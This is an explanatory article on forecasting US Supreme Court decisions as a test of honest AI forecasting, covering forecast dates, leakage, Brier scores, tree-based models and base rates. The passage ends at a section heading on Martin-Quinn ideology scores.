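# Predicting court decisions as a test of honest AI forecasting

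## What it means to forecast a court decision

Court forecasting means saying how a court will rule before it does. Researchers have used statistics to do this since the mid-twentieth century, mostly for the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices decide a few dozen argued cases a year. Early models used a few coded facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process the text of the lawyers' filings. Researchers now use court cases to test how well these models forecast.

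Predicting court decisions tests forecasting only if the forecast is honest, meaning that it uses only what people could know on its stated date. Most published work does not meet this condition. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) discusses a review by Medvedeva and McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually did so. Many of the others gave the model text from the finished judgment, which contains the verdict.

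### One case from start to finish

The tariff litigation of 2025 shows what an outsider can see at each stage of a case. President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly every US trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The dispute was over whether that word covers tariffs. Two sets of challengers sued in separate courts. Learning Resources, a maker of educational toys, sued in the federal district court in Washington, which ruled against the tariffs on 29 May 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* page. V.O.S. Selections, a wine importer, sued in the Court of International Trade, won there the same month, and won again in August before the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases. Each ruling was public as soon as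 the court issued it.

A party that wants the Supreme Court to review its case files a petition for a writ of certiorari. According to the U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures* guide, the Court receives more than 7,000 of these petitions a year and takes a case when four justices vote to hear it. The Supreme Court's docket, or public log, for *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2025) shows that the toy company filed its petition on 17 June. The Court granted it on 9 September, joined the case with a second one and set a fast timetable. At this stage outsiders can read the lower courts' reasoning, the petitions and the exact legal question, but they usually do not know which justices voted to take the case.

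The government then filed its written argument, called a brief, on 19 September. The challengers filed theirs on 20 October, and the government replied on 30 October. Outside groups, including economists, former judges and members of Congress, filed more than forty briefs. The justices questioned the lawyers in open court on 5 November.

The public record stops after argument, when the justices meet in a closed conference without clerks or staff. Each speaks and then votes in order of seniority, starting with the Chief Justice. Under the schedule that U.S. Courts describe, they take up a case argued on a Wednesday, as this one was, that Friday. The senior justice in the majority assigns the opinion, drafts circulate, and in rare cases a justice switches sides after reading them. The justices therefore probably reached a provisional result by about 7 November 2025, and anyone forecasting after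 that was guessing at a vote that had already taken place. The Court published its decision on 20 February 2026, 107 days after argument, holding by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs.

### The forecast date

A forecast of such a case is a conditional probability:

P(outcome | information public at the forecast date)

The forecast date is the cutoff for the information a forecaster can use. A later date usually makes the problem easier. In the tariff case, Fox Business' *Prediction markets put Trump tariff win at 24%* reported that traders on Kalshi, a market where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, gave the government a 25% chance of winning after oral argument, 20 points lower than before. On the morning of the ruling, the price on a rival market, Polymarket, was 24%, according to Benzinga (2026). Nearly all of the useful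 movement came on the day of the argument, so waiting longer added very little.

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) measured the same effect over a whole term rather than a single case. Stiglitz trained a language model on Supreme Court cases from 2010 onward and tested it on October Term 2024 (OT2024), the Court's working year from October 2024 to summer 2025. A second version was trained on the same data without anything from oral argument. The full version predicted 82% of case outcomes correctly and the reduced version 71%, slightly worse than guessing "reverse" every time (73%). An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the forecast was made.

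Later information can also mislead. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location records, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to permit the searches at issue. The justices then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, uses the outcome to warn against confident predictions based on how the justices seem to lean at argument.

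Even a seemingly harmless input such as the decision date can leak information about the result, because unanimous decisions tend to come out sooner than divided ones. *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025) records that the unanimous TikTok ruling came 8 days after argument, while the 6–3 ruling in *Skrmetti*, on medical care for transgender minors, took 197. For this reason, Stiglitz cuts off the information for each case at the end of oral argument and leaves out the decision date, which earlier models included. A forecaster could fairly take into account that three months had passed without a tariff ruling if the forecast was dated early February 2026, but not if it was dated 5 November.

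### Affirm, reverse, and the nine votes

The Court can affirm a lower court's judgment, which leaves it standing, or reverse it, which overturns it. The Court can also vacate a judgment, which cancels it without necessarily settling the dispute the other way. Prediction studies commonly count vacated judgments as "reverse", so that every case has one of two labels.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling affirmed the Federal Circuit's judgment in *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections, Inc* (2026) but vacated the district court's judgment in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) and ordered that case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. Learning Resources, a toy company, was right about the law but had sued in the wrong court. A footnote in the opinion, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), explains that challenges of this kind belong exclusively in the Court of International Trade. A forecaster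 who correctly expected the government to lose and predicted "affirm" in both cases would have scored one hit and one miss.

The wording of the question carries a similar risk. Writing for the forecasting firm Good Judgment, Adler points out in *One Question, Two Tariffs* that the litigation covered two groups of tariffs with different legal justifications, and that the Court could have upheld one and struck down the other. Good Judgment asked about each group separately. Polymarket combined them in one contract, which resolved without ambiguity only because the Court treated both groups alike.

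Case outcomes and individual votes are separate targets. Case-level accuracy is the share of outcomes a forecaster gets right, and vote-level accuracy is the share of justices' votes. If the Court reverses 5–4 and a model gets every vote right except that of one justice in the majority, its vote-level accuracy is 89% but it gets the case wrong. If the Court reverses 9–0 and a model predicted a 5–4 reversal, it gets the case right with only 56% of the votes. The two measures can also rank forecasters in opposite orders. For OT2024, Stiglitz reports that the model got 74% of votes and 82% of cases right, while the players of FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction league, got 81% of votes and 76% of cases. The players could also read commentary and revise their forecasts until shortly before each ruling, so their forecast dates were later than the model's.

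Forecasting a case from the probabilities of individual votes requires an assumption about how the justices' votes are correlated. If each of the nine justices has a 60% chance of voting to reverse and they decide independently, the chance of at least five votes to reverse is about 73%. If all nine always voted the same way, the chance would be 60%.

### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy treats a probability above one half as a prediction of reversal and counts how many predictions come true. It ignores confidence, so a forecast of 51% earns the same credit as one of 99%. The Brier score takes confidence into account. With *p* for the forecast probability of reversal and *y* for the result (1 if the Court reverses, 0 if it affirms), it is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all cases. Lower is better: zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are five invented cases:

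| Case | Forecast of reversal | Result | Right side of 50%? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | reversed (1) | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.80 | reversed (1) | yes | 0.04 |
| C | 0.70 | affirmed (0) | no | 0.49 |
| D | 0.60 | reversed (1) | yes | 0.16 |
| E | 0.30 | affirmed (0) | yes | 0.09 |

Accuracy is four out of five, or 80%. The squared errors add up to 0.79, which gives a Brier score of 0.158. More than half of the total comes from case C. A second forecaster who picked the same sides with 99% confidence every time would also have 80% accuracy but a worse Brier score of about 0.196, because a nearly certain forecast that turns out wrong has a squared error of almost 1. Calculated the same way, Kalshi's price for a government win in the tariff case had a squared error of about 0.20 before the argument and 0.06 after it.

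A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of reversal end in reversal. The five cases in the table are too few to test this, since no probability occurs twice. The usual method sorts many forecasts into bands and compares the average forecast in each band with the observed frequency. Stiglitz used ten bands for roughly 500 votes and found an average gap of about 6 percentage points. The 56 case outcomes could support at most three bands, and the gap was 9 points. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing nothing about a particular case, for example by answering 70% for every case if the Court reverses 70% of the time.

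A Brier score therefore needs a sensible comparison. Stiglitz reports 0.17 for the model's vote forecasts, against 0.35 for an easily beaten rule that predicts reversal with complete certainty. A constant forecast of 65%, the share of votes cast for reversal that term, would have scored about 0.23, so the model still does better, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

### Why courts, and why not

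According to Kapoor and colleagues, an AI system is easier to evaluate when there is a clear correct answer and the information that bears on it is accessible. The Supreme Court meets the first condition better than most forecasting subjects because it announces each ruling on a known date and normally either affirms or reverses the lower court. Some cases each year don't fit either label. Of the 62 entries from federal appeals courts that Truscott and Feldman list for October Term 2024, the Court reversed 44, affirmed 15 and dismissed three without deciding them. In another case, over a religious charter school in Oklahoma, the justices split 4–4, which left the lower court's decision in place, and the Court did not disclose how each justice voted.

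Opinions can reasonably differ on the second condition. Kapoor and colleagues class court prediction among the hard tasks to evaluate, because the available documents may omit context, results depend on particular judges, and the law changes. These problems are probably mildest for the Supreme Court, where the same nine people hear almost every case and the filings and arguments are public. But the justices' conference discussions are private, and nobody knows how much that limits the accuracy of forecasts. Human forecasts help because they show how well people predicted decisions with similar material. Law professors and appellate lawyers predicted the 2002 term case by case, and FantasySCOTUS, the betting markets and Good Judgment have produced more forecasts since.

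The chief drawback is the small number of cases, about 55 to 65 argued cases a term. According to Ballotpedia's *Robe & Gavel* (2026), the Court accepted 59 for the 2025–26 term and dismissed one. Stiglitz's 82% is 46 cases out of 56, and with so few the statistical margin runs from roughly 70% to 90%. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 41. Counting votes gives larger numbers (Feldman has 495 for the 2025–26 term), but the nine votes in a case are far from independent. Pooling many terms helps, but it mixes courts with different members and different politics.

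The Court also picks its own cases. It turns away nearly all petitions and tends to review rulings it suspects are wrong, so skill at forecasting its decisions may not carry over to ordinary appeals. News reports, law reviews, databases and encyclopedias cover those decisions at length, so a language model with a knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data supposedly ends) later than the ruling may just remember the result.

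A forecaster can score well without forecasting in three ways. The first is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model through, for example, the text of the judgment, a decision date or an article in the training data. The second is hindsight, where someone who already knows the result writes the case summary and selects and arranges the facts to fit. The third is relying on base rates, the frequencies of each outcome across all cases, without studying the case itself. By the count in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court cases, October term 2026-2027* (2026), predicting "reverse" for every decision since 2007 would have been right 71% of the time.

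## Statistical models of Supreme Court votes

The statistical models that preceded language models link the coded facts of past cases to the justices' votes. These models cannot copy the verdict from a judgment because their input does not include the judgment. Leakage can still occur through the coded facts and through the choice of training and test cases.

### From case facts to a predicted vote

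Most of the models in this section use classification trees. A classification tree is a series of questions about a case that ends in a prediction. To build one for a justice, a program starts with all of that justice's past votes and tries every question that can be answered from the coded facts. It keeps the question that best separates votes to reverse from votes to affirm, divides the votes by the answer, and repeats the process within each group.

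One common measure of separation is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* of the votes were to reverse, it equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when all the votes went the same way and 0.5 when they split evenly. Take an invented justice with 100 past votes, 60 of them to reverse, for an impurity of 0.48. Suppose the justice voted to reverse in 14 of the 20 cases in which the federal government brought the appeal, and in 46 of the other 80. Dividing the votes by that fact lowers the average impurity only to 0.475. Suppose also that the justice voted to reverse 42 of 50 liberal rulings from lower courts but only 18 of 50 conservative ones. That question lowers the average to about 0.365, so the program asks it first. A second question, about the subject of the case, then divides the conservative rulings further:

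| Lower court's ruling | Subject of the case | Past votes to reverse | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any | 42 of 50 | Reverse |
| Conservative | Economic | 14 of 20 | Reverse |
| Conservative | Anything else | 4 of 30 | Affirm |

A new case from a lower court that ruled conservatively on a police search belongs in the bottom row. The tree predicts a vote to affirm and estimates a 13% chance (4 in 30) of a vote to reverse.

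This tree matches 82 of the 100 votes used to build it, while a rule that always predicts "reverse" matches 60. The 82% is weak evidence of how well the tree would predict future cases, because a program allowed enough questions could put every past vote in its own group and match all 100 without finding any pattern that would hold next year. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on cases not used to build the tree.

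### The 2002 forecasting contest

The best-known test of such trees used cases that the Court had not yet decided. In *The supreme court forecasting project* (2004), Ruger, Kim and colleagues obtained predictions for every case argued in October Term 2002 from a statistical model and from legal specialists. They posted both sets on a public website before oral argument, which makes them registered forecasts, meaning predictions recorded with a public date before the court rules. A shorter article by the same team, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), also describes the design.

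The model used six facts about each case:

- the federal circuit (the regional appeals court) it came from
- the issue area
- the type of petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn the ruling
- the type of respondent, the party defending the ruling
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The team picked these facts because they were available before argument and plausibly related to the result. It did not rely on any theory of how judges decide.

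The program built eleven trees from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. One tree predicted whether a decision would be unanimously liberal, and another predicted whether it would be unanimously conservative. If exactly one of these two trees predicted a unanimous decision, the program used that prediction as its forecast. Otherwise, the remaining nine trees, one per justice, predicted the individual votes, and some of these trees used the predicted votes of other justices as inputs.

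The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor shows how coarse the method was. If the lower court's ruling was liberal, the tree predicted on that fact alone that O'Connor would vote to reverse. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, an appeals court had upheld a law school's use of race in admissions, which counts as a liberal ruling, so the model predicted a vote to reverse and was wrong. *Gratz v. Bollinger*, about undergraduate admissions, had the same six coded facts, so the model made the same prediction and was right. O'Connor voted differently in the two cases because the admissions policies differed, and the model had no information about that difference.

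The human forecasters were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Of these 83 specialists, 38 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each predicted only cases in their own field. They could consult any source but did not discuss their predictions with others assigned to the same case.

The model got 51 of 68 case outcomes right, or 75.0%. The specialists got 101 of their 171 individual predictions of case outcomes right, or 59.1%. On the votes of individual justices, the model was right 66.7% of the time and the specialists 67.9%. Martin and colleagues attribute most of the difference in case outcomes to the justices in the ideological middle of the Court. The specialists predicted the most liberal and most conservative justices well but did worst on O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. The model predicted her votes considerably better.

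The 59% figure somewhat understates how accurate the specialists were as a group. Most cases had two or three specialists, whose majority view can be treated as a single forecast. By that measure, they were right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and tied in seven, which is 65.6% accuracy excluding ties. If a third specialist had broken each tie with the group's usual accuracy, the figure would be 64.7%, and the difference from the model's accuracy would no longer be statistically significant.

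The specialists also did significantly better than the model in eight cases about the powers of the courts themselves, which mostly depended on narrow procedural questions. In one of these, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the Court had to decide whether the wording of a statute stopped a defendant from moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three specialists correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The text of the statute probably mattered more here than who the parties were, and the model's six facts did not cover it.

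This is still one of the cleanest tests in the field, but it has weaknesses. With 68 cases, the statistical margin around the model's score runs from roughly 64% to 84%. The team also left out eight of the 76 argued cases: three that the Court dismissed, two in which the justices tied, and three whose results were too ambiguous to code. More awkwardly, a bug in the code made the forecasts first posted on the website differ from the trees' predictions, and the team later replaced them with corrected ones. The trees relied only on earlier cases, so the correction need not have introduced hindsight, but the public record is less clear than a registered forecast's should be.

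### A forest for two centuries

The 2002 model worked only for the nine justices who served together from 1994, when Justice Breyer joined, to 2005, when the membership next changed. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) set out to build a model that could run in any term with any justices.

They used a random forest, which is a large collection of classification trees. A single tree is unstable because a few different cases in the training data can change its first test and every test below it. In a random forest, the program builds each tree from a random sample of the past votes, using only a random selection of the facts. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the forest averages their predictions for a new case. If 70 of 100 trees predict "reverse" and 30 predict "affirm", the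 forest predicts "reverse".

Katz and colleagues took their data from the Supreme Court Database, a public dataset that covers decisions back to 1791 and has up to 240 variables for each case. They used about fifteen of these, including the issue, the parties and the lower court. From these they calculated others, including how often each justice had voted to reverse, dissented or taken the liberal side, and how far the lower court's ruling was from the justice's usual position. They then turned every category into a separate yes-or-no column, which produced a table with 1,501 columns.

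Their test was a backtest, which treated decided cases as if they were still pending. At the start of each term, the program updated the forest using all previous terms. It then predicted the whole new term without further training, so a December decision did not affect the prediction for a January case. While the Court's membership stayed the same, the program added five trees to the forest each term. When a justice left or joined, it started a new forest.

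Katz and colleagues' model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015. They compared it with a simple rule that predicts whichever result was more common over the previous ten terms. This rule correctly predicted 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes. They chose ten terms because, in hindsight, that length gave the rule nearly its best possible score, which made the comparison demanding.

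The 70.2% figure is hard to apply to the present because it covers such a long period. For most of its history the Court affirmed more often than it reversed, and it reversed in only about 40% of the cases in the dataset. The model had its longest run of success from the late nineteenth century onward. Under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, the model's results fell relative to both the ten-term rule and "always reverse". Katz and colleagues observed that the Roberts Court seemed harder to predict than the courts just before it, but they could not tell whether this reflected a lasting change in the Court.

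### Adding the justices' questions

Oral argument provides information that the older coded facts lack. In *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) derived 55 variables from transcripts of arguments held from 2005 to 2015 and combined them with fields from the Supreme Court Database. A decision tree built on such data might split cases first by whether the government is the respondent, then by whether lower courts had disagreed on the legal question, and then by whether Justice Kennedy spoke often.

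Their method, boosting, builds trees one after another. The program builds the first tree with all past cases weighted equally, then builds each later tree with more weight on the cases the previous one got wrong. A combined vote of all the trees gives the prediction, though each tree alone may be only slightly better than chance.

The combined model got 74.0% of case outcomes right, against 68.0% for always predicting that the petitioner wins. Nearly all of the improvement came from oral argument:

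| Inputs | Case outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Database fields only | 60.6% |
| Oral argument only | 72.5% |
| Both | 74.0% |
| None (petitioner always wins) | 68.0% |

The model did seven percentage points worse than the simple rule when it used only the database fields. The full model did six points better than the rule. Kaufman and colleagues describe this gain as about seven extra cases a term out of roughly 80, but 6% of 80 is closer to five. The gain was largest in 6–3 decisions, where the full model got 73% right and the simple rule 60%. In 5–4 decisions, which tend to attract the most public interest, the model got 66% right and the rule 62%.

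The rise from 70% to 74% may not reflect steady progress, because the two tests differ in what information they leak to the models. Three kinds of leakage affect one or both tests.

### Facts coded from the finished opinion

The Supreme Court Database's coders work from the Court's opinions, so several fields that look like background information depend on text written after the outcome was known. According to the codebook, the coders identify the issue from the Court's statements about what the case concerns. They also record the Court's reason for granting review, if it gives one. They mark disagreement among the lower-court judges only if the Supreme Court's majority opinion mentions it, according to the database's *Lower Court Disagreement* page. Katz and colleagues used all three fields as inputs, although they describe their data as available before the decision.

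The field for disagreement shows how this can reveal a result. Justices who reverse have an obvious reason to mention that a lower-court judge had already taken their side, while a dissent below is less useful to justices who affirm. If opinions follow this pattern, a "yes" in the field partly reflects the reversal itself. A forecaster could look up whether a lower-court judge dissented, but not whether the Supreme Court would later mention it.

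The liberal or conservative label on the lower court's ruling has a similar but less obvious problem. According to the Supreme Court Database's *Lower Court Disposition Direction* page, this label follows the same definitions as the label on the Supreme Court's own decision, and those definitions vary with the issue. A post on the political science site Good Authority gives the example of *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States*, a 1969 case about a joint operating agreement between two newspapers. A ruling for the newspapers counts as liberal if the coder treats it as a free speech case, but conservative if the coder treats it as an antitrust case.

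Suppose a conservative Court reviews a lower-court ruling in favor of two such newspapers, and the coder expects conservative Courts to reach conservative results. If the Court reverses, the newspapers lose. That result is conservative only under the free speech heading, so the coder picks free speech, and the lower court's ruling is labeled "liberal". If the Court affirms, the newspapers win. That result is conservative only under the antitrust heading, so the coder picks antitrust, and the same lower-court ruling is labeled "conservative". A tree that predicts "reverse" after liberal rulings and "affirm" after conservative ones would be right both times, because the lower-court label depends on what the Supreme Court decided.

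Real coders are unlikely to be this consistent, but there is evidence that they have such a tendency. Harvey and Woodruff (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, examined a sample of comparable cases and found that the choice of issue code depended on both how the Court had disposed of the case and the justices' known preferences. This suggests that assigning codes after the ruling can change the coding. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that coders assign some of their variables after the ruling, but they see no way in which this would affect the coding.

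Models probably don't gain much accuracy from this, though the exact amount is unclear. The model that Kaufman and colleagues trained on database fields alone was only 60.6% accurate, and it should have done much better if those fields revealed many outcomes. The problem is also avoidable. For the 2002 forecasts, Martin and colleagues applied the database's coding rules to the petitioner's brief, which exists before the argument. This takes more work, but anyone forecasting a pending case has to do it anyway, because the database has no entry for the case yet.

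### The date of the ruling

Katz and colleagues also gave their model the number of days between argument and decision, which helps because unanimous rulings tend to come sooner. They anticipated the objection that this uses future information and replied that a forecaster could start the count at zero on the day of argument and increase it until the case was decided.

This defense works only for a forecast dated on the morning of the ruling. If the Court rules 40 days after argument, the backtest uses a delay of 40 days, but nobody on day 40 knows that the ruling is about to come. A divided case that will take 200 days has also been pending for 40 days at that point, and the model would treat it like a case decided quickly. The published accuracy therefore describes only the last possible forecast in each case.

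Kaufman and colleagues roughly measured how much information from after oral argument can improve a model's accuracy. They rebuilt an earlier model, {Marshall}+, which had a reported accuracy of 70.2%. Some of its inputs, such as the month of the ruling, were not available until after argument. Without those inputs, the rebuilt model did no better than always picking the petitioner, which gives 68% accuracy. When they put the late inputs back, accuracy returned to about its original level. The model's whole apparent advantage over the simple rule may therefore have come from facts that nobody had on the day of argument.

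### Shuffling cases from the same term

The 74% from Kaufman and colleagues does not depend on the month of the ruling, but their testing method let the model use later information in another way. They used tenfold cross-validation, which shuffles the cases, divides them into ten groups, and tests the model on each group after training it on the other nine. This method is standard in machine learning and works well when the cases are independent and their order does not matter.

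Court cases are decided over time, but when the program tests a case from 2008, its training data includes about nine-tenths of the other cases from that year and cases from as late as 2015. Stiglitz points out that cases in the same term share influences, such as the administration's attitude toward the Court, the public mood and relations among the justices. If the justices were unusually skeptical of the government one year, a model could learn this from the year's other decisions and apply it to the test case. A forecaster at the start of the term would not have had those decisions.

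Shuffling the data also allows a model to learn from later terms. Justice Kagan, for example, joined the Court in 2010, and a model tested on arguments from her first year could draw on how cases turned out after her questions in 2013 or 2014. A chronological split prevents this, so Katz and colleagues' 70% and Kaufman and colleagues' 74% are not directly comparable.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Kaufman and colleagues report that another model, CourtCast, did better in their tests than the 70% its developers had published. They attribute this partly to using cross-validation instead of a single split, but they also had more years of training data and more accurate transcripts, so it is impossible to say how much the shuffling contributed. Stiglitz describes the leakage as a risk but does not estimate its size.

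### Predicting one vote from the other eight

*Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011) reports 83% accuracy in predicting individual votes, the highest among these older studies. Its model predicts one justice's vote in a case from the other eight justices' votes in the same case. The Court publishes all nine votes together, so nobody could use the model to forecast a ruling.

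The method sorts justices into groups that tend to vote alike and cases into groups that tend to divide the justices the same way. It assumes that the chance of a vote for the petitioner depends only on the justice's group and the case's group, and it averages over many possible groupings. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo applied it to the first 150 straightforward cases of each set of nine justices between 1953 and 2004, leaving out cases in which any justice did not take part or wrote a separate concurrence.

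Much of the 83% comes from the eight known votes alone. Predicting that the ninth justice sided with the majority of the other eight is right 71% of the time. This rule is right for all nine justices in a unanimous case and for eight of the nine in an 8–1 case, but in 5–4 cases it is right only 28% of the time. For each of the five justices in the majority, the others are tied 4–4 and the prediction is a coin toss. For each of the four dissenters, the others are split 5–3 the other way and the prediction is always wrong. The full model correctly predicts 77% of the votes in these cases, which is strong evidence that the justices vote in stable blocs.

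Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compare their 83% with the 67.9% and 66.7% of the specialists and the model in the 2002 contest, and call their method more accurate. They say that a direct comparison is not straightforward, but the more basic problem is that their method had eight of the nine votes in each case, while the 2002 forecasters had none. Eight votes already settle the outcome of a case unless they are tied. The study is still useful because it shows how strongly the justices' votes depend on one another.

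### The older models on a recent term

The original tests cover different periods, use different inputs and divide their cases differently. Stiglitz removed some of these differences by rebuilding two of the models and testing them on October Term 2024 after training them only on earlier terms. The table shows the new results beside the published ones.

| Model | Original test | Votes | Cases | Votes, OT2024 | Cases, OT2024 |
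|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger and colleagues | OT2002 | 67% | 75% | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues | 1816–2015 | 72% | 70% | 68% | 75% |
| Katz and colleagues, only inputs known at argument | – | – | – | 68% | 73% |
| Always "reverse" | – | – | – | 65% | 73% |

The rebuilt models differ from the originals. Stiglitz trained the Katz model on about 80,000 votes since 1946 instead of the full two centuries. The Ruger model needed larger changes because its original design relied on a long period with the same nine justices, and the present group had sat together for only two terms before OT2024. Trained on those two terms, the model predicted 70% of cases correctly. Stiglitz therefore trained it on all cases since 2010 and dropped the feature that used some justices' predicted votes to predict others. That version predicted 72% correctly.

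The Katz model beat "always reverse" by two percentage points with all its original inputs, but lost that advantage when Stiglitz limited it to what was known at argument. Two points is one case in a term of 56 decisions, so the rerun cannot show precisely how much the later information helps. Still, a score of 75%, which beat the specialists in 2002, was barely better in 2024 than always predicting reversal.

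The results for individual votes are slightly more favorable. Both models predicted 68% of votes correctly, three percentage points more than "always reverse", or about 15 votes out of 500. That may reflect some real information about individual justices, but it was too little to improve the forecasts of who would win. Stiglitz did not rerun the boosted trees of Kaufman and colleagues, so there is no result from a chronological test on the same term to compare with their 74%.

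## Base rates and ideology as rival explanations of accuracy

A model that correctly predicts 75% of Supreme Court decisions may have learned a good deal about law, or only that the Court usually reverses and that justices tend to vote with their ideological allies. These regularities can produce a respectable score without any knowledge of the individual case, so the first step in judging a model is to measure how accurate predictions based on them alone would be.

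### Why the Court usually reverses

Katz and colleagues found that the Supreme Court reversed in 63% of its cases over the 35 terms to 2015. The rate has been higher since 2007, at 71%. Ordinary appeals courts mostly affirm. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Boston, had a reversal rate of 14.4% in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*. *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* reports that over the twentieth century the federal appeals courts reversed in roughly 30% of their published decisions and the Supreme Court in around 60%.

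The difference comes mainly from how cases arrive. A party that loses a federal trial can usually appeal without needing permission, so appeals courts hear many weak appeals. The Supreme Court chooses its cases. *Predicting Supreme Court Certiorari Grants* (Feldman, 2025) reports that it accepts about 1% of all petitions, and 3–5% of those whose filers pay the court fee. Stiglitz gives the usual explanation for how this selection affects outcomes: justices seldom want to use one of their few hearings to confirm a decision they think is right.

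An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the Court receives 7,000 petitions and would reverse in 5% of them, or 350, if it heard them all. It accepts 12% of those 350 and 0.3% of the rest. It then reverses in 42 cases and affirms in about 20, a reversal rate of 68%, even though the justices agree with the lower court in 95% of the petitions.

The rate stays below 100% partly because four justices can agree to hear a case but cannot reverse on their own. The Court also takes cases to settle disagreements between appeals courts, and it may pick a case from the court it ends up siding with. Other courts that choose their cases show a similar pattern. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in 75.8% of the 64 cases it heard in 2025–26, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*.

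The reversal rate also changes over time. In Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, published after October Term 2025, attorneys said the justices had found fault with the appeals courts less often than in the previous few terms. The attorneys thought circuit judges were probably adjusting to the conservative majority. A forecaster who relies on last year's reversal rate assumes that this kind of adjustment is slow.

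### Why litigated disputes might split evenly

Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that plaintiffs should tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard, provided that both sides have the same amount at stake. They reasoned that the two sides settle the cases with an obvious winner.

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), set out the model behind this claim. Every dispute has a position on a line, for instance according to how careless the defendant was. The law sets a threshold on the line, and the plaintiff wins every case at or beyond it. Both sides know the threshold, but each estimates the position of the case with some random error. From that estimate each side works out a probability that the plaintiff will win, P_p for the plaintiff and P_d for the defendant. They go to trial only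 if

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

where C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S their combined cost of settling, and J the damages. In other words, the plaintiff must be more optimistic than the defendant by enough to justify the extra cost of a trial. With damages of $100,000, trial costs of $30,000 and settlement costs of $10,000, the gap has to exceed 20 percentage points.

Gaps of that size arise mostly in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the threshold and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. They put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points, and they go to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the probabilities would be about 2% and 0.1%, and the parties would settle. The cases that reach trial therefore cluster around the threshold, with roughly equal numbers on each side.

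Priest and Klein used graphs to argue that the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink toward zero, and Lee and Klerman (2016) first proved it formally. Real litigants are less accurate than that. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies find trial win rates other than 50%, although one by Waldfogel found rates very close to 50% where few cases went to trial. The broader claim, that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes, has much better support. Studdert and Mello had experts review medical malpractice files and found that 10% of the claims involving a real medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of the others.

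Supreme Court cases go through both kinds of selection. The parties decline to settle, which favors close cases, and the justices then choose rulings they doubt, which makes reversal more likely. Stiglitz looked for both effects in a language model's forecasts for October Term 2024. The average forecast probability of reversal was about 65%, and very few cases had a probability near zero or one. The average was highest in economic cases, at 69%, and lowest in criminal procedure, at 54%, perhaps because defendants facing prison will pursue weaker claims.

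Stiglitz takes this as broad support for Priest and Klein's theory, adjusted for the Court's choice of cases. The support is weaker than it looks, because a model with almost no useful information about the cases would also give most of them a probability near the base rate. The cluster around 65% may therefore reflect the model's lack of information as much as the closeness of the disputes.

### The simple rules a model has to beat

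The simplest rule, always predicting "reverse", works well only for the modern Court. Katz and colleagues also tried a rule that predicts whichever result is more common over the Court's entire history. Because older Courts mostly affirmed, this rule still predicts "affirm" today, and they calculated that it would take decades of unanimous reversals to change that prediction. The rule would have been right in 27% of OT2024 cases.

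Their ten-term rule, which looks back only a decade, avoids this problem. It makes the same predictions as "always reverse" for the present Court, because reversals have been the majority throughout that period. The two rules differ only when the Court's habits change, so the ten-term rule is the fairer comparison for a model tested over two centuries.

A forecaster can also use a narrower base rate, such as the record of the court below. According to Truscott and Feldman's figures for OT2024, the Court reversed in all eight cases from the Fourth Circuit, ten of 13 from the Fifth and two of four from the Sixth. These differences make the narrower rate tempting, but it is risky to use with so few cases, because one or two can turn a seemingly favored court into a disfavored one. Adding earlier terms gives more cases, but those cases may involve different judges.

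### Ideology, and how Martin-Quinn scores measure it

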